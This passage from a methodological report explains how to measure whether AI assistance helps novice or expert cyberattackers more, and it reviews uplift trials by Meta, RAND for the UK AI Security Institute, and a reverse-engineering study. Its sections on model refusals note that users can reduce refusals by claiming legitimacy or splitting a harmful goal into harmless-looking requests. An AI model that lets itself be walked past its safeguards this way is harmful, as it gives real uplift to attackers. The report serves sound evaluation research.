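"No interaction" therefore has a clear meaning only when researchers name the scale, and *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines it separately for differences, ratios and odds ratios. The statistical model determines which of these a trial tests. In a logistic model like the one above, an interaction is a departure from effects that multiply the odds, as *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) explains. In a linear model of probabilities, it is a departure from effects that add up in percentage points. *Interaction between two exposures* (Huang, Kockum and Stridh, 2020) describes how to calculate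 both kinds of interaction from a single regression.

Part of the disagreement between scales is unavoidable. If AI doubles everyone's success rate, experts gain more percentage points because they start higher. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves more generally that two factors whose effects on a risk multiply raise it by more than the sum of their separate effects. If AI instead multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same amount, experts who start near 100 per cent can gain fewer points than novices. An expert who starts at 90 per cent reaches 97.3 per cent when the odds quadruple, a gain of 7.3 points compared with the novice's 12.4.

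The right scale depends on the risk question. Percentage points give the number of extra successes when the number of attempts is known. In this example, AI would add 124 successes per 1,000 attempts by novices and 300 per 1,000 by experts. Ratios of success rates are useful when analysts know only how many attacks succeed now. If novices currently succeed 50 times a year and make the same number of attempts with AI, they would succeed about 174 times. Odds ratios help researchers compare AI's effect across tasks of different difficulty, but they do not directly predict a number of attacks. Readers can calculate all three if a trial reports success rates with and without AI at each skill level.

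### Why separate tests for each group mislead

Researchers sometimes test for a statistically significant effect of AI separately among novices and experts, then conclude that AI helped only the group with the significant result. This is a mistake, because a significant effect in only one group does not show that the effects differ.

An effect can be significant in one group and not in another only because the groups differ in size. Suppose a trial has 120 novices and 30 experts, and AI raises the success rate from 40 to 60 per cent in both groups. The effect is significant among the novices (p = 0.03) but not among the experts (p = 0.26), although it is the same size. Experts are expensive to recruit, so many cyber trials are likely to have this imbalance.

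Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*, point out that the problem is larger than the arbitrary boundary between p = 0.049 and p = 0.051. A post on Gelman's blog, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), compares p = 0.005, which most researchers would call strong evidence, with p = 0.2, which they would ignore. The two estimates are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. Because both are uncertain, the difference between them has a larger standard error than either estimate, and the gap is only about 1.1 times that larger standard error. A gap that large would often occur by chance.

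Testing each skill group separately can also miss a real difference between them. If AI raises novices' success by 15 points and lowers experts' by 15, each with a standard error of 10, neither effect is significant, but the 30-point difference between the effects is significant (p = 0.03).

The correct method is to estimate the difference between the groups' effects and report its interval. The guidelines therefore recommend interaction terms instead of tests within subgroups, and naming the subgroups before seeing the data. Aguirre and colleagues found gains of 18 points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Whether the 13-point difference is evidence of skill levelling depends on its uncertainty, so it needs an interval too.

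This method needs a large trial. Dividing participants into two equal skill groups doubles the variance of each group's estimated uplift, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again. The standard error of the difference is therefore twice that of the average uplift, so estimating the difference as precisely takes four times as many people, the same figure the guidelines give. With success rates near 50 per cent and one task per person, a trial needs about 780 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20-point difference in uplift between the groups at p < 0.05. It needs about 1,330 at p < 0.005, the stricter threshold the guidelines recommend for new claims about AI. The median trial in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110. Giving each person several tasks reduces the number of people required, but it can't remove the differences between them.

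### Operators and tasks on one scale

When operators attempt many tasks, researchers can use an item response model like Riedl and Weidmann's. The simplest version, the Rasch model, places operators and tasks on the same log-odds scale. An operator whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it, and an operator one unit higher has a 73 per cent chance. The common scale lets researchers compare operators who attempted different tasks, as long as enough tasks are shared between operators.

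AI's effect can also be measured as a distance on the shared scale. In the invented example above, the novice is 2 units below the expert, and AI moves the novice up by 1.7 units. The novice with AI is therefore slightly worse than the expert without it on every task, easy or hard.

AI may help with some tasks much more than others. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) describes a model for drug trials that allows for this kind of variation. It adds a treatment effect to the Rasch model and lets that effect vary from item to item. The items in the drug trials are questions about symptoms. In a cyber trial, they would be tasks, and the model could show that an agent helps with writing code but not with exploring an unfamiliar network. A model without this variation assumes that AI would have the same effect on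 any other set of tasks, so its intervals will be too narrow for claims about hacking in general.

These models can give badly biased estimates if they assume that AI helps everyone equally. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) used simulated data to test a related model that makes this assumption. The model's estimates became substantially biased when the effect varied even mildly between people, although the true average effect was unchanged. Including *δ* lets the effect vary with skill, but the effect may still differ between people with the same skill. A simple check is to compare the model's estimated uplift for each skill group with the raw difference between that group's success rates with and without AI. Randomisation makes the raw difference unbiased whatever the model assumes.

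### Partial pooling for small groups

Some groups are too small to analyse alone, such as experts in one security specialism. Partial pooling moves each group's estimate towards the overall estimate, and moves it further the less precise it is:

pooled estimate = *w* × group estimate + (1 − *w*) × overall estimate

*w* = *τ*<sup>2</sup> / (*τ*<sup>2</sup> + *SE*<sup>2</sup>)

*SE* is the standard error of the group's own estimate, and *τ* is the standard deviation of the true uplift across groups. Suppose the overall uplift is 15 points and *τ* is 10. If 100 specialists in web security gain 25 points with a standard error of 10, *w* is 0.5 and the pooled estimate is 20 points. If eight specialists in another field gain 45 points with a standard error of 35, *w* is below 0.08 and the pooled estimate is about 17 points. The smaller group's result has little effect on its pooled estimate, which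 is appropriate when one or two lucky successes could have produced that gain.

Pooling can also hide a real difference between novices and experts, because pulling both groups' estimates towards one average shrinks the gap between them along with the noise. It is better to pull each group's estimate towards the uplift that the interaction model predicts for its skill level. *τ* is also hard to estimate from only four or five groups, so researchers should check whether their conclusions hold for several plausible values of it.

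### Sorted groups and causal forests

A trial may record dozens of characteristics besides skill, and researchers may not know in advance which of them matter. If they try one subgroup after another until something is significant, they will find patterns that are only noise. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, counted 189 randomised trials in leading economics journals and found that 40 per cent reported at least one subgroup analysis. They propose a method for estimating sorted group effects, which searches for patterns in one set of people and measures them in another:

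1. Divide the participants at random into two halves.
2. In one half, train a machine-learning model to predict each person's uplift from characteristics recorded before the trial.
3. Use that model to sort the other half into groups, from the lowest predicted uplift to the highest.
4. Within each group, estimate uplift by comparing people with and without AI.
5. Repeat this with many random splits and report the median results, with an adjustment for the uncertainty that splitting adds.

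If the model predicts badly, the groups show similar uplift, but the estimates remain valid because they come from people whose data were not used to train it. Researchers can also compare the people who gained most with those who gained least, and might find that the first group had lower pre-test scores. Repeating the split matters because researchers who use only one could, even unintentionally, look for a split that supports what they already believe.

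A causal forest estimates uplift for each combination of characteristics. It builds many decision trees, which divide people into groups whose uplift seems to differ, and averages the results. But Chernozhukov and colleagues note that the theory behind its confidence intervals applies only when there are very few characteristics.

Small cyber trials rarely have enough people for either method. With 110 participants, each half has 55 people, and sorting a half into five groups leaves 11 people in each. The standard error of uplift in a group that small is about 30 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval would extend almost 60 points on either side of the estimate. Averaging over many splits makes the result more stable but does not make up for the small number of participants.

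Each extra characteristic makes the problem worse. Chernozhukov and colleagues cite a mathematical limit on how fast any method can learn an unknown pattern. With *N* people and *d* characteristics, the worst-case error shrinks no faster than *N*<sup>−*p*/(2*p* + *d*)</sup>, where *p* measures how smooth the pattern is. At that rate, if *p* is 2, halving the error takes about 6 times as many people with one characteristic and 128 times as many with ten. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) warns that machine learning may fail to find varying effects when samples are small and characteristics are many.

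Researchers testing whether skill changes uplift usually don't need machine learning to search for moderators, because they have already chosen skill as the one to test. An interaction model uses every participant to estimate a single coefficient for how uplift varies with skill. Machine learning would be more useful if research teams combined individual data from many trials, which the guidelines encourage, but the trials would need comparable measures of skill.

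### Completion time when many people never finish

Completion time is difficult to analyse when many participants fail. Aguirre and colleagues report that, among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. AI can also change who finishes, so the people who finished with AI may be different kinds of people from those who finished without it.

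Suppose ten novices have eight hours for a challenge. Without AI, two would finish, in 2 and 4 hours. With AI, those two would finish in 1 and 2 hours, and three who would otherwise have failed would finish in 5, 6 and 7 hours. The average time among finishers rises from 3 hours to 4.2, even though AI slows nobody down. This distortion can also differ between skill levels, because AI can add more new finishers to a group in which more people would have failed without it.

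One remedy is to include everyone and count each person who fails as having used the full eight hours. The average time used then falls from 7 hours to 6.1, which correctly shows a saving. Researchers can calculate this saving separately for novices and experts and subtract one from the other, as they do with success rates. The saving only includes time within the limit, so a longer limit would change it.

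Survival analysis treats a failure as a completion time of more than eight hours. Medical researchers use the same method for patients who are still alive when a study ends. Its most common form, the Cox model, estimates the rate at which people who are still working finish, and it can include the same terms for AI access, skill and their interaction. It is safer to count participants who give up early as unfinished at eight hours, because the model normally assumes that people who leave would have done as well as those who stay, and people probably give up because they are stuck.

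The basic Cox model also assumes that AI multiplies the finishing rate by the same factor throughout the exercise. An agent may break this assumption by solving a challenge in the first half hour or not at all. In that case, researchers can report the share of novices and of experts who had finished after one, four and eight hours, with and without AI.

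## What can make a skill pattern appear when there is none?

A trial can appear to show skill levelling or expert amplification even when AI helps everyone equally. For example, an exercise may leave experts no room to improve, or an expert may score low on a skill test because of a bad day. Randomising AI access prevents some but not all of these errors.

### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

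A ceiling effect, the opposite of a floor effect, occurs when a task is so easy that nearly everyone succeeds. Suppose an exercise consists of steps in a fixed order. In the time available, a typical novice completes 2 steps without AI and 5 with it, while a typical expert completes 7 without AI and 10 with it. AI helps each of them complete three more steps, but a trial's results could show almost any skill pattern, depending on how long the exercise is and how it is scored.

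| Exercise and scoring | Novice, without → with AI | Expert, without → with AI | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, one point each | 2 → 5 | 7 → 10 | Equal gains |
| 8 steps, one point each | 2 → 5 | 7 → 8 | Skill levelling |
| 4 steps, pass or fail | Fail → pass | Pass → pass | AI helps only novices |
| 9 steps, pass or fail | Fail → fail | Fail → pass | AI helps only experts |
| 15 steps, pass or fail | Fail → fail | Fail → fail | AI helps nobody |

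Each result is correct for its own exercise. If most real targets were as easy as the 4-step exercise, novices would gain most. But it would be a mistake to conclude from that exercise that AI does little for experts in general, because nearly all of them could finish it without AI.

If 90 per cent of experts finish a task without AI, AI can't raise their success rate by more than 10 points, however good it is. This limit can make AI seem to help experts less than novices. To reveal such limits, a trial should report how many people in each skill group scored nothing without AI and how many got full marks. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by first trying out the tasks on a few novices and experts, and by giving credit for partial progress. When people already get full marks without AI, completion times may still show a gain.

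A ceiling effect can also look like an effect of experience. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a study of lung-cancer imaging, a radiologist with 26 years of experience became significantly more accurate with AI, while one with 15 years did not. The less experienced radiologist had done better without AI, so the researchers suggested that a ceiling effect left less room to improve. But with only two radiologists, the difference could also come from how much each trusted the AI.

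### Luck in the skill test

A test score depends partly on skill and partly on luck, such as which tasks came up. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If reliability is 0.5, people who score one standard deviation below average are on average only half that far below in real skill. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, low scorers tend to do better on a retest even without help, and high scorers tend to do worse.

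In the following invented example, the average score is 50, the standard deviation is 10 and the reliability is 0.5. AI adds 8 points to everyone's score.

| Group | Pre-test | Later test without AI | Later test with AI | Before-and-after gain with AI | Uplift compared with people without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 40 | 45 | 53 | +13 | +8 |
| Experts | 60 | 55 | 63 | +3 | +8 |

Luck in the pre-test alone can make novices appear to gain 5 points and experts appear to lose 5, a 10-point difference in a before-and-after comparison. With a randomised control group, novices without AI also improve by 5 points, so subtracting their gain leaves only the effect of AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues' comparison of stronger and weaker consultants lacked this correction.

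The textbook chapter *Limitations of the pre-post design* shows how much a test's reliability affects retest scores. In a simulation, two groups of children took a test and then a retest, with nothing happening to them in between. Among children who first scored more than one standard deviation below average, those whose test had a reliability of 0.2 averaged slightly above the overall mean on the retest, while those whose test had a reliability of 0.8 still averaged 1.16 standard deviations below it.

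People can also improve on a second test because they know what to expect. The same chapter describes a study in which children's language comprehension improved after training with a computer game, but an untrained group improved just as much. Comparing results with a control group therefore accounts for gains from practice as well as luck.

Even in a randomised trial, subtracting each person's pre-test score can create a false effect. Suppose AI has no effect, but by chance the AI group averages 48 on the pre-test above and the control group averages 52. On the later test, the groups will average about 49 and 51. The AI group gains a point and the control group loses one, so AI appears to add 2 points. Simulations by the statistician Martin Bland show that subtracting the pre-test score reverses such an imbalance instead of removing it. If the imbalance occurs only among novices, the result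 looks like skill levelling. Including the pre-test score in the statistical model avoids this, because the model estimates how much of the initial difference persists.

### A study of 140 radiologists

A control group doesn't help if researchers use the same results twice. In some trials, each person does some tasks with AI and some without. The unaided tasks may then provide both the person's skill score and the baseline for their uplift. Someone who has bad luck on those tasks gets a low skill score and also a large apparent uplift, because the baseline is too low. If uplift really has nothing to do with skill, then

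apparent extra uplift for each point of lower skill = 1 − reliability

When scores have a reliability of 0.5, a person who scores 10 points below average appears to gain 5 points more from AI than an average person does.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) found an error of this kind in their own data in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. They studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. The radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 possible findings. With AI, they also saw its probabilities. The researchers measured the radiologists' error as the distance from the average judgement of five specialists.

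In a study of radiologists, the association between skill and benefit from AI was not statistically significant under split sampling, which measures the benefit on one case and skill on the radiologist's other unaided cases. When the study calculated both from the same cases, each extra point of unaided error was associated with about 0.36 points more benefit from AI (p < 0.001). Taken alone, that result would be strong evidence of skill levelling.

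Experience didn't predict who benefited either. Yu and colleagues first split the radiologists by how much AI had actually helped them, to show the difference a perfect predictor would find. AI reduced error by 0.47 points in the half it helped more and increased it by 0.36 in the other half. They then split the radiologists by the benefit predicted from their years of experience, specialism in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. AI reduced error by 0.07 points in the half predicted to benefit more and by 0.09 in the other half. Each estimate was uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but the difference it found was far smaller than the one a perfect predictor would find.

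The AI's accuracy mattered more. The AI reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average when its probability was within 20 points of the specialists' judgement, and increased their error by about 17 points when it was off by more than 80. The second figure comes from only 371 judgements.

Other radiology research suggests that AI has a levelling effect. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a review, found that less experienced readers benefited more in several studies, but many of these had only one reader at a given level of experience. Martin's analysis of 227 radiologists also linked lower unaided accuracy to larger gains, but this is convincing only if it measured skill and gain from separate readings. Yu and colleagues' study included only radiologists, so its result is weak evidence about people whose skills differ as much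 as those of a security novice and a professional attacker. It is better evidence against using years of experience to rank professionals.

### Groups based on predicted performance

Researchers without a skill test may use characteristics such as age, job and certificates to predict how well each person would have done without AI, then compare uplift between people with low and high predictions. They usually fit the prediction equation to the trial's control group, since only those people worked without AI. *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2018) shows that this can substantially bias the uplift estimates.

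The equation fits the control group's luck as well as its skill. When someone in that group does badly by chance, the equation predicts lower results for people with the same characteristics, so that person is more likely to be put in the low group. The results of people with AI weren't used to fit the equation, so their luck doesn't affect which group they are put in. In the low group, researchers therefore compare unlucky people without AI to people with AI who had average luck, which makes AI look more helpful than it is. In the high group, the people without AI were lucky, so AI looks less helpful than it is.

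The bias can be large even when the characteristics are useless. Suppose a control group of 50 people has scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the researchers use ten characteristics unrelated to hacking. The equation will explain about a fifth of the variation in scores by chance. If the researchers split everyone at the median prediction, people without AI will score about 7 points below average in the low half and 7 above average in the high half. People with AI will score about the same in both halves. An AI system that had no effect would therefore appear to add 7 points for "novices" and take 7 away from "experts".

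Gains at the bottom of the skill range and matching losses at the top are a warning sign that the skill pattern may not be real, especially when a small trial uses many characteristics. With 500 people in the control group, the error in this example would be about 2 points.

Abadie and colleagues propose two remedies. In the leave-one-out method, researchers calculate each control participant's prediction from an equation fitted to everyone else in the control group, so that participants' own luck can't determine their skill group. In the split-sample method, they fit the equation to a random part of the control group and use the rest to measure uplift. They repeat this with many splits and average the results. A test taken before randomisation is simpler because it groups people without using their trial results.

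### Comparing the best with the best

Competition results, such as those from Hack The Box, often come as rankings. Comparing the top 5 per cent of people with AI to the top 5 per cent without it may not show how much AI helps experts, because the two groups may contain different kinds of people. In the invented example below, AI helps only operator C, who is below average without it.

| Final rank | Without AI | With AI | Gap at this rank | Real uplift of the person who held this rank without AI |
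|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A, 80 points | C, 90 points | +10 | 0 |
| 2nd | B, 60 points | A, 80 points | +20 | 0 |
| 3rd | C, 40 points | B, 60 points | +20 | +50 |
| 4th | D, 20 points | D, 20 points | 0 | 0 |

A and B gained nothing from AI and moved down a rank because C overtook them, yet the gaps suggest that AI helps everyone except the weakest operator. A real trial can't show directly which operators gained, because nobody does the same exercise both with and without AI under identical conditions. *Distributional Impact Analysis* (Bedoya, Bittarello and colleagues, 2018) therefore separates a programme's effect on the overall spread of results from its effects on individuals, which take stronger assumptions to estimate.

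The gap at the top is the effect on experts only if every person would have the same rank with AI as without it, an assumption economists call rank invariance. Dong and Shen (2015), in *Testing for Rank Invariance or Similarity in Program Evaluation*, point out that even a student and an identical clone could rank differently on the same test by luck. They therefore also consider rank similarity, which requires only that each person has the same chance of reaching any given rank with the treatment as without it. The same kinds of people then occupy the top ranks in both groups, and a person's expected uplift is the average of the gaps at the ranks they might reach, weighted by the chance of reaching each one. For example, an expert with a 60 per cent chance of a rank where the gap is 10 points, and a 40 per cent chance of one where it is 20, has an expected uplift of 14 points.

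AI may well break this assumption too. Riedl and Weidmann found that the ability to work alone and the ability to work with AI are distinct, so people who use AI unusually well can overtake people with more security skill. Researchers can check for this by comparing the pre-test scores of the top finishers in the group with AI and the group without it. If the scores differ, the gap between the two groups' top results mixes AI's effect with a change in who reached the top. The top finishers could still differ in something nobody measured even if their scores match. The check is also weak in small trials, since the top 5 per cent of 55 people is about three.

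Dong and Shen applied a more formal version of the check to a large American job-training programme. They strongly rejected rank similarity for both men and women, so the gap between high earners with and without training was not a reliable measure of training's effect on high earners. A cyber trial does not need to assume rank similarity if it decides who counts as an expert before anyone gets AI.

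### Noisy skill scores

Luck in a skill test can hide a real pattern as well as create a false one. Suppose uplift falls by 10 points for each standard deviation of real security skill. If the test has a reliability of 0.5, operators whose scores differ by that same amount will differ, on average, by only half as much in real skill, so the trial will show a fall of 5 points.

When an analysis includes two skills, the same noise can create a pattern for a skill that has no effect. Suppose AI-use skill doesn't affect uplift, has a correlation of 0.6 with security skill, and is measured perfectly. An analysis with both scores then shows uplift falling by about 3.9 points for security skill and 3.7 for AI-use skill. AI-use skill appears to matter because it helps predict the part of security skill that the noisy test missed. A reader might wrongly conclude that people who are good with AI gain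 less from it.

Researchers can detect this by calculating the security score from only some of the test's tasks and then adding the rest. If adding tasks makes the estimated effect of security skill grow and that of AI-use skill shrink, noise is a likely cause. Under the usual assumptions about test length, a test with a reliability of 0.5 reaches 0.67 at twice the length and 0.8 at four times. Yu and colleagues instead corrected their estimates for noise. In the simplest case, with one skill, the correction divides the estimate by the reliability, so with a reliability of 0.5, 5 points becomes 10 again. The standard error also doubles, so the correction can't replace a better test.

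### Unequal use of AI

Suppose using AI raises anyone's success rate by 20 percentage points, but only half of the novices with access use it, compared with 90 per cent of the experts. Access then raises the success rate by 10 points for novices and 18 for experts, which looks like expert amplification. Bedoya and colleagues warn that comparisons by assigned access mix differences in use with differences in effect, and recommend studying the two separately.

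Comparing people who chose to use AI with those who didn't can make AI seem to help novices more than experts. If the more capable novices are the ones who try AI, their higher success rate will look like uplift even if the AI didn't help them. Experts might show no such difference if nearly all of them use it.

Usage records show whether one group used the AI more than the other. If nobody in the control group uses AI, researchers can divide each group's uplift from access by the share of people who used it, which gives 20 points for both groups in this example. This works only if access has no effect on people who don't use the system. Researchers also need to supervise the control group, because experts who secretly use their own AI tools would make expert uplift look smaller than it is.

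### Unequal refusals

AI systems refuse some requests for help with attacks, and they may refuse one skill group more than another. Experts may ask for more specific offensive work and get more refusals, or they may be better at explaining that the work is legitimate and get fewer. Suppose that AI again adds 20 points for anyone it helps, but refusals leave 40 per cent of experts and 10 per cent of novices without useful help. Average uplift is then 12 points for experts and 18 for novices. If the two percentages were swapped, the trial would show expert amplification instead.

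If the public can use a model only with its safeguards in place, this difference is a real part of uplift. But it misleads anyone who uses the result to predict how much the model would help without those safeguards, or how much a later model with different safeguards would help.

Researchers should record refusals for each skill group and task. They shouldn't drop the attempts in which the AI refused, because they can't tell which attempts in the control group would have met a refusal. If refusals are more common on hard tasks, dropping those attempts leaves the AI group with easier tasks than the control group and makes AI look more helpful than it is. A better method is to give a randomly chosen third group a version of the same model that refuses less, in a secure test environment. If novices and experts gain equally from that version but not from the ordinary one, refusals probably caused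 the difference.

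## What did cyber trials find when the AI was a chat assistant?

In three studies of security tasks, less skilled people gained more from a chat assistant than more skilled people did. The evidence for this pattern, called skill levelling, is weak. In two of the studies, the gains in completing attacks were generally not statistically significant. The third found a significant gain for novices, but it measured how quickly people understood a program, and none of its participants were complete beginners.

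DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes cyber war games from June 2023 in which people with different amounts of technical or hacking experience had help from either ChatGPT or search engines. The results, together with a review of published work, suggested that both sophisticated and unsophisticated attackers could benefit from AI in some phases of an attack, most notably social engineering (deceiving people into helping the attacker).

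### Meta's two-hour experiment

Meta, which develops the Llama models, tested a chat assistant on its own employees. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 62 volunteers. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but were not security experts.

Each participant first spent an hour on a challenge from Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service, with search engines but no AI. They then spent an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty, where the researchers encouraged them to use Llama 3 405B through a chat window. The challenges had several phases, from exploring the network to exploiting a weakness and gaining more control of the system. The researchers recorded how many phases each participant completed and how long the phases took.

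| Group | Phases completed in the AI hour | Time per phase in the AI hour |
|---|---|---|
| 31 novices | 22% more | 9 min 12 s less |
| 31 experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s less |

Wan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in success for either group, and they note that the study could detect only large effects because results varied so much between people. The percentages are also relative, so if novices averaged one phase each without AI, a 22 per cent increase would be about one extra phase for every five novices. No novice completed every phase of either challenge, and the phases that novices may have finished faster with AI would not have taken them much longer without it.

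The experts' comments suggest why the assistant did little for them. One found it good at weighing possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits to try. Another complained that it often slowed the work by trying to be too helpful. Some novices said it reduced their mental effort and that they felt they learned faster.

In a separate test, Meta had Llama 3 models attack a Windows computer on their own in 85 runs. The models found network services efficiently, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. If the chat assistant had the same limits, it could help people find services, which experts can already do, but add little when they tried to exploit weaknesses, where novices probably needed the most help.

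The design makes even the direction of the results uncertain. Because everyone used AI in the second hour, the change from the first hour to the second combines three effects:

measured change = effect of AI + effect of going second + difference between the challenges

The volunteers had just spent an hour attacking another system, and Wan and colleagues list learning from that hour as one possible explanation for the differences. Novices probably had more to learn from it than experts did. If an hour's practice led novices to complete 22 per cent more phases and made no difference to experts, the assistant would appear to help novices more than experts by about as much as Meta found, even if it helped nobody. Subtracting one group's change from the other's doesn't correct for this, because it removes only the influences that affect both groups equally.

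Other factors may have made AI look less helpful than it was. Some volunteers may have felt more rushed in the second hour, when they used AI, because it ran over into scheduled meetings. Some also hesitated to interrupt the AI's long answers because they wanted to give the researchers a complete record. Meta could have reduced most of these problems by having a random half of each skill group use AI in the first hour and using each challenge equally often with and without AI.

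Wan and colleagues conclude that any benefits for novices were marginal and inconsistent. That was a fair reading in July 2024, but the study provides little evidence about what later models can do.

### RAND's trial of novices and technical participants

A larger trial avoided the problem of order by giving only half of its participants access to AI. The research organisation RAND ran it for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues had 157 people attempt challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The models available included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sperisen and colleagues report that participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots.

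AISI wanted evidence about lower-skilled attackers, so the trial compared novices with "technical participants" instead of expert hackers. Sperisen and colleagues report that some of the technical participants had a cybersecurity background.

On the easiest of the three attack chains, uplift was 18 points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence of higher uplift among novices. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, a floor effect that would have hidden any difference in uplift between the skill tiers.

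A rough calculation shows how little a 13-point difference can establish in a trial of this size. Suppose the two tiers were equally large, so that there were about 39 people in each of the four groups (novices and technical participants, with and without AI). Suppose also that about 30 per cent of each group completed the chain. These are assumptions for illustration, not RAND's figures. The standard error of one group's completion rate is then

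√(0.3 × 0.7 / 39) ≈ 7.3 percentage points

An uplift is the difference between two of these rates, so its standard error is √2 times that of a single rate, or 10.4 points. The difference between two uplifts depends on all four rates, so its standard error is twice that of a single rate, or 14.7 points. Multiplying 14.7 by 1.96 gives an approximate 95 per cent interval of ±29 points for the difference between the tiers.

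| Estimate | Percentage points | Illustrative 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Novice uplift | 18 | −2 to 38 |
| Technical uplift | 5 | −15 to 25 |
| Average of the two uplifts | 11.5 | −3 to 26 |
| Novice uplift minus technical uplift | 13 | −16 to 42 |

On these assumptions, the result is consistent with AI helping novices much more than experts, but also with AI helping both equally or helping experts moderately more. Thirteen points is about five people out of 39, so the difference between the tiers would have disappeared if five fewer novices with AI had completed the chain.

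The 13-point difference is still weak evidence for skill levelling. If we assume that all differences, in either direction, were equally plausible before the trial, the odds are about four to one that novices gained more. But those odds include the possibility that they gained only slightly more, which would matter little for risk.

Other assumptions change the interval's width but not the conclusion. If half of each group completed the chain, the interval would be ±31 points. If each person attempted only one of the three chains, each group would have about 13 people, and the interval would be about ±50 points. At a completion rate of 30 per cent, a trial would need about 1,560 people, ten times as many as RAND's trial had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real 13-point difference at p < 0.05.

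Novices also gained more speed from AI, finishing 2.2 times faster with it, while technical participants finished 1.4 times faster. However, these speed results are no more reliable. If about 30 per cent of each group finished, each average would come from only about 12 people.

### Help at the start of an attack

Each of RAND's attack chains was a series of questions, and AI helped novices most with the first ones. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave novices some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than an "execution" boost that would have improved their performance on every task.

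Onboarding uplift and execution uplift affect the results of a chain of questions differently. In this invented example, a novice without AI has a 50 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, and can attempt a question only after getting the previous one right. In the onboarding case, AI raises the chance to 80 per cent on the first question and has no effect afterwards. In the execution case, it raises the chance to 70 per cent on every question. The table shows how many novices get through each question.

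| Question | Without AI | Onboarding uplift | Execution uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 80% (+30 points) | 70% (+20 points) |
| Second | 25% | 40% (+15 points) | 49% (+24 points) |
| Third | 12.5% | 20% (+7.5 points) | 34.3% (+21.8 points) |

With onboarding uplift, the gain from AI shrinks at each step because most of the people it helps past the first question fail later. With execution uplift, the gain stays at around 20 points at every step. RAND's results look more like the onboarding case. But the gain could also shrink because later questions are harder and AI helps less with them, even if AI has no special effect on beginners' motivation.

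The risk depends partly on whether AI supplied skills or motivation. A real attacker could use the basic skills that a novice learns from AI. Gains in motivation are harder to generalize from trials to real attacks, because real attackers may already be determined to continue. RAND still advises companies' security teams to prepare for attackers to be more persistent when they have AI.

Aguirre and colleagues report that refusals made participants less efficient. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 per cent of those people needed three or more follow-ups. That is roughly 16 people, or about one in five of all AI users.

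But a model may still help with a harmful goal if each request looks harmless. Che, Poveda and colleagues examine this possibility in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, using eight tasks that a low-skill attacker might realistically attempt. They study how code from mid-2025 models helps novices, whom they expect to gain the most from AI-assisted coding. Because the study focuses on novices, it can't show whether they gain more than skilled people do.

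### Novices and experts in reverse engineering

The strongest evidence that novices gain more comes from reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. Attackers use it to find software weaknesses, and defenders use it to analyse malware. *Decompiling the Synergy*, by Basque, Doria and colleagues, studied 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts.

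Each person examined two programs written for the study in the style of a CTF. Each program had 26 functions, which are sections of code that each do a particular job, and flaws that would let an attacker read a protected string. Participants had to explain in writing how to get the string but did not have to carry out the attack. Two researchers independently scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and agreed on 98 per cent of the individual points.

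Participants had AI features for one of the two programs, chosen at random, and saw the programs in random order. Neither practice nor differences in difficulty should therefore favour AI on average, whereas practice may have favoured it in Meta's study. The AI features were part of IDA Pro, a widely used reverse-engineering tool. Participants could right-click to ask a model such as GPT-4o to summarise a function, give its variables clearer names or look for vulnerabilities. They could also type questions into a chat box. The AI was an assistant rather than an agent because participants still decided what to examine and what to conclude.

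Basque and colleagues calculated each person's understanding rate by dividing their score by the minutes they spent. Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, a rise of about 98 per cent before rounding (p = 0.03). Novices' rate with AI was not significantly different from that of experts, whether or not the experts had AI. Experts had a slightly higher rate with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

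The models' skill at recognising well-known algorithms, such as standard ways to encode or encrypt data, helps to explain this pattern. The models accurately named 85 per cent of the functions that contained such algorithms, while people named 66 per cent accurately. On other functions, the models were right 57 per cent of the time and people 65 per cent, but the difference was not significant.

With AI, experts got through four of the well-known functions more than twice as fast, but they spent more than three times as long on two functions with custom logic. Basque and colleagues interpret this as experts shifting their effort towards the harder parts of the program, with little overall gain in speed.

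AI also misled some participants. Three people reported a type of vulnerability that did not exist after the AI suggested it, and they spent more than three times as long as average on the functions involved. Basque and colleagues write that such false claims harmed some experts. People who used the vulnerability-finding feature more tended to have lower scores, though they may have used it because they were already stuck. Ten explanations written with AI contained a misunderstanding, the same number as without AI, so AI seems to have introduced a new kind of error without making errors more common.

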